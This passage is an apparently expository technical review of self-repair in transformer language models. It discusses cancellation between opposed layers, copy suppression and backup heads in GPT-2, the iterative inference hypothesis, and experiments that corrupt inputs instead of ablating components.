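Two layers could oppose each other because something earlier drives both, in which case ablating the first would not change the second. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues changed how much of one layer's output reached the next. If $a$ is the layer's output and $x$ is the stream before it, the next layer received

$$x + (1+\alpha)\,a$$

with $\alpha$ running from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.1. At 0 nothing changes, at 1 the output doubles, and at −1 it disappears, so the next layer's input is the same as under zero ablation of the whole preceding layer.

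The next layer's opposition was nearly proportional to $1+\alpha$ wherever the pattern existed. At $\alpha = -1$, some layers, especially early ones, wrote in the direction of the missing output instead of against it. Patrawala and colleagues connect this reversal with self-repair but caution that extreme values of $\alpha$ create states that don't occur in ordinary use or training. They add that the reversal may come from a self-repair mechanism unrelated to the cancelling.

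A reversal can occur without a backup switching on. In an invented example, the earlier layer's output has length 1, and the next layer contributes $0.1 - 0.3(1+\alpha)$ in the same direction. Like Ahmad and colleagues' formula, this expression combines a constant with a term that counteracts the signal.

| $\alpha$ | Strength of the output that reaches the next layer | Next layer's contribution in that direction |
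|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0 | +0.1 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | −0.2 |
| 1 | 2 | −0.5 |

Removing the output raises the next layer's contribution by 0.3, which offsets 30% of the loss. Of this rise, 0.2 comes from the layer no longer cancelling the output, and 0.1 from support that the cancelling outweighed in the intact run. The layer follows one rule throughout, with no threshold. The nearly straight lines in the real data fit this account, but they show cosine similarity, which also depends on the length of the next layer's output, so the contribution itself may not change in exactly a straight line.

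The small changes in $\alpha$ matter most for the question of artefacts, because a layer output 10% stronger or weaker than usual is probably well within what the model produces on ordinary text, and the next layer already adjusts to it. When Patrawala and colleagues raised $\alpha$ above 2, more than tripling the output, the correction began to weaken.

Scaling changes only the strength of an output, not its content, so the test does not show how the next layer would respond to an output from another text. Patrawala and colleagues partly addressed this by estimating, for 50 cases of opposed neighbours, how the later layer responds to small changes in each direction. They looked at the 50 directions in which the earlier layer's output was strongest. These account for only a little over 15% of the variance in that output. In one large group of these directions, the later layer cancelled a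 change almost completely, and in another it increased the change by about half.

The estimate is accurate to about 5% only for changes of up to a tenth of the layer's output, and an ablation usually makes a much larger change. If the same responses held for changes that large, an ablation would cause complete compensation in the first group, whatever the replacement, because the next layer would cancel the new value as fully as the old one. In the second group it would cause breakage, because removing 1 unit would cause a loss of 1.5 units.

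### Correction in models without this pattern

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show opposed neighbouring layers. But Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair in GPT-2 models, so cancellation between neighbouring layers can't be the general explanation. It also fits the Hydra effect poorly, since ablating attention layer 18 in Chinchilla 7B mainly changed attention layer 20, not layer 19.

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that dropout may explain the exceptions, because Phi-3 and GPT-2 both apply it after their attention and MLP layers. A layer that precisely cancels its neighbour's output would do harm whenever dropout had already removed that output, so training with dropout might discourage such cancellation. Wang and colleagues had proposed that dropout encourages backup heads. Both ideas could be right, in which case GPT-2 would have more backup heads and less cancellation than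 most models. But the two exceptional families may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to dropout.

Opposed neighbours are most common in the first two thirds of a model, but studies of self-repair have found compensating components mainly near the end. Ahmad and colleagues attribute the self-repair finding to the usual method, which measures a component's direct effect on the logits and becomes less reliable further from the output. These studies may therefore have missed compensation in earlier layers.

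Single heads in GPT-2 small correct the predictions of earlier layers even when no component is ablated. McDougall and colleagues describe the best-understood case in *Copy Suppression* (2023). If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, head 10.7 lowers that token's logit. This is the head's main role across all the training text, and it accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. It makes the model's confidence more accurate by reducing naive copying. *Copy Suppression* attributes 39% of the self-repair in a narrow task to this suppression weakening after researchers ablate an overconfident copying head.

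The remaining 61% must come from something else, and Gupta and colleagues found signs of a separate backup response in Pythia-410M. As they removed ten heads that retrieve the right name, one at a time, copy suppression fell almost to zero while the response of the backup heads grew. Unless the suppressing heads start to support the answer, weakening their suppression can restore only about as much as it had been taking away, so further compensation has to come from other parts of the model.

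Gupta and colleagues also removed the retrieval heads' output only from the inputs of selected later heads. Copy suppression heads then suppressed less, which is expected if they react directly to the names that earlier heads promote. The backup heads had contributed more after a full ablation, but here their contribution hardly changed or fell slightly. Their response to full ablation must therefore depend on changes elsewhere in the network, not just on the missing direct input.

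### Heads that respond to their own output

GPT-2 small's backup name movers also copy names in some ordinary text, so ablation does not create their ability to copy. It may still trigger the copying, because in the task with two names they copy little until a researcher intervenes. Rushing and Nanda do not report how often the backups copy names in ordinary text, or whether they do so mainly where the usual name movers have failed. Copying mainly in those cases would be the closest natural equivalent of backup behaviour.

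Rushing and Nanda also tested whether a head responds when its output is already in the residual stream. They recorded a head's output, reran the model with that output added to the residual stream the head reads, and measured the head's direct effect again. Some heads, which they call self-repressing, wrote less. For one of these, L21H1 in GPT-2 Medium, they added the output at one, three and five times its original strength, and the reduction grew in proportion. Other heads wrote more, and some did a mixture of both.

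Self-repression could produce backup behaviour. If two heads write similar outputs, the later one would write less when the earlier one is active and more when the earlier one is ablated. But the experiment added each head's own output, not another head's. Normalisation may also contribute to the reduction, since a strong addition usually lengthens the residual stream vector, and normalising it then shrinks everything else the head reads. It is harder to see how normalisation would make other heads write more. Adding five times a head's output is also unnatural, although adding it once may resemble a run in which another head has already written a similar output.

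Some heads seem to have no substitutes. Rushing and Nanda's impression is that models repair neither induction heads nor previous-token heads, which pass on information from the token just before. They suggest that these tasks may be so basic that the model always relies on particular heads for them. Other tasks may be too complex or demanding for many heads to share. The self-repair formula may also miss some repair of previous-token heads, because they work largely through later heads.

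### What iterative inference predicts

Rushing and Nanda discuss these results as evidence for the iterative inference hypothesis. It holds that many layers treat the residual stream as a guess at the final answer and reduce the error that remains, instead of each doing a fixed step in a long chain. A simple version shows why this would produce compensation under every ablation method. Let $y_l$ be the right token's logit after layer $l$, and let $T$ be the value that later layers can work out from the text. Each layer closes a share $\eta$ of the gap:

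$$y_{l+1} = y_l + \eta\,(T - y_l)$$

If an ablation lowers the logit by $d$ without changing $T$, the loss left after $n$ more layers is

$$d\,(1-\eta)^n$$

With $\eta = 0.2$ and five later layers, about 33% of any loss remains. If zero ablation removes 3, mean ablation 1 and resample ablation 2, the final losses are 0.98, 0.33 and 0.66. The layers restore 67% of the loss in each case, so the amounts restored differ only because the ablations remove different amounts. If an inserted value pushed the logit too high, the excess would shrink in the same way.

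In this version, self-repair should be strongest for earlier heads because more layers follow them, but Rushing and Nanda report it mainly for heads in later layers. One reason may be that later layers cannot compute $T$ without the early heads. The equation also predicts the same share of repair for every token and no overcorrection, whereas repair in the models they measured varied across tokens and was sometimes an overcorrection.

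Their own version relies on signals instead of a numerical error. An early part of the model writes a signal that a task, such as copying a name, needs doing. The first head that can do the task does it, and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete. If a researcher ablates that head, the first signal remains and a later head can respond to it.

This version predicts repair under all three methods only if the replacement lacks the completion signal. Zeros lack it, and most outputs from general text would too. An output from another sentence with two names might carry the signal together with the wrong name, so later heads would not correct the error. An average over such sentences might also carry the signal. If so, differences between ablation methods could reflect how a real backup system works rather than an artefact.

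Balef and colleagues cite self-repair as support for iterative inference. Using iterative inference to explain self-repair would therefore be circular unless the hypothesis also had support from runs with no ablation. Belrose, Furman and colleagues provide some in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). They compared the output of each layer in a network with the direction that would increase the prediction error fastest. The two pointed in opposing directions at least 95% of the time, so nearly every output tended to reduce the error.

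That result shows that layers improve the prediction on average, but the hypothesis predicts self-repair only if layers respond to the error that remains, which the result does not establish. For example, a layer that added 0.1 to the correct logit on every run would reduce the error each time, but it would still add only 0.1 after an ablation, so it would not compensate for the ablation.

### Damaging the text instead of the network

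If later layers reduce errors from any source, they should also reduce errors that start in the input. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, tested this by corrupting inputs while leaving the network intact. They trained two small transformers without MLP layers, one with 4 layers and one with 10, to continue error-free number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. At test time they replaced some of the numbers but always left the last number and the correct answer unchanged.

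They also tested five existing language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on science questions, common-sense questions and questions about a passage. They deleted words, replaced them with words such as "the" and "of", scrambled letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. In one example, a question about George warming his hands began "an wants to warm or a the by rubbing them", while the answer choices stayed intact. Deleting and replacing words did the most damage, and irrelevant sentences did the least.

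To test whether recovery depended on particular heads, Garg and Beck made some or all heads in one layer of the 10-layer model attend equally to every earlier position. The table shows accuracy when they replaced numbers with 0. The last column averages the results over the ten possible layers.

| Share of numbers replaced | No heads ablated | All eight heads in one layer ablated |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | 95.3% |
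| 30% | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 50% | 22.6% | 22.5% |

No single layer's attention pattern seems essential. If one layer had been essential and the others irrelevant, the average in the first row would have fallen to about 85%. This intervention differs from zero, mean and resample ablation because a head that attends equally everywhere still passes on an average of the text's content. Accuracy also can't show whether the other layers changed their contributions or were already contributing enough.

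Other measurements point to redundancy rather than late correction. Garg and Beck compared the model's state at the last position on the corrupted sequence with its state on the original. When the model answered correctly, the cosine similarity stayed at about 0.95 through all the layers. When it failed, the similarity fell to about 0.40 by the end. If later layers had repaired an early error at that position, the similarity in the successful runs would have dropped and then recovered. Number sequences with a constant step are redundant, since any intact pair of neighbouring numbers gives the step.

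Training may also explain part of the recovery. The small models never saw a corrupted sequence in training, but Garg and Beck used 10% dropout, so the models did learn to work with missing internal values. Further training on corrupted sequences helped much more. After extra training on sequences with half their numbers corrupted, the 10-layer model could tolerate 90% corruption before its accuracy fell to one half, compared with 40% before the extra training.

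Corrupted text can also be off-distribution. The small models were trained only on clean sequences, so a 0 in the middle of a run of five-digit numbers was very different from their training data. Larger models' training data probably included many misspellings, but few sentences in which half the words are random function words. Garg and Beck trained simple classifiers to tell corrupted inputs from clean ones by the model's internal state. On the science questions, the classifiers scored 0.95 to 0.97 at the first layer (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) and higher at later layers. This shows that the states differ, but not that the corrupted ones are off-distribution, since a classifier could separate English from French just as easily.

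Corrupted text avoids a mismatch inside the network. Every component works from the same corrupted prompt, so a single input produces all the activations. Recovery therefore can't be a reaction to one component's output contradicting the others. But Garg and Beck measured whether models still gave the right answer, not how direct effects changed, so their results do not show that the same parts compensate for an ablation and help with damaged text.
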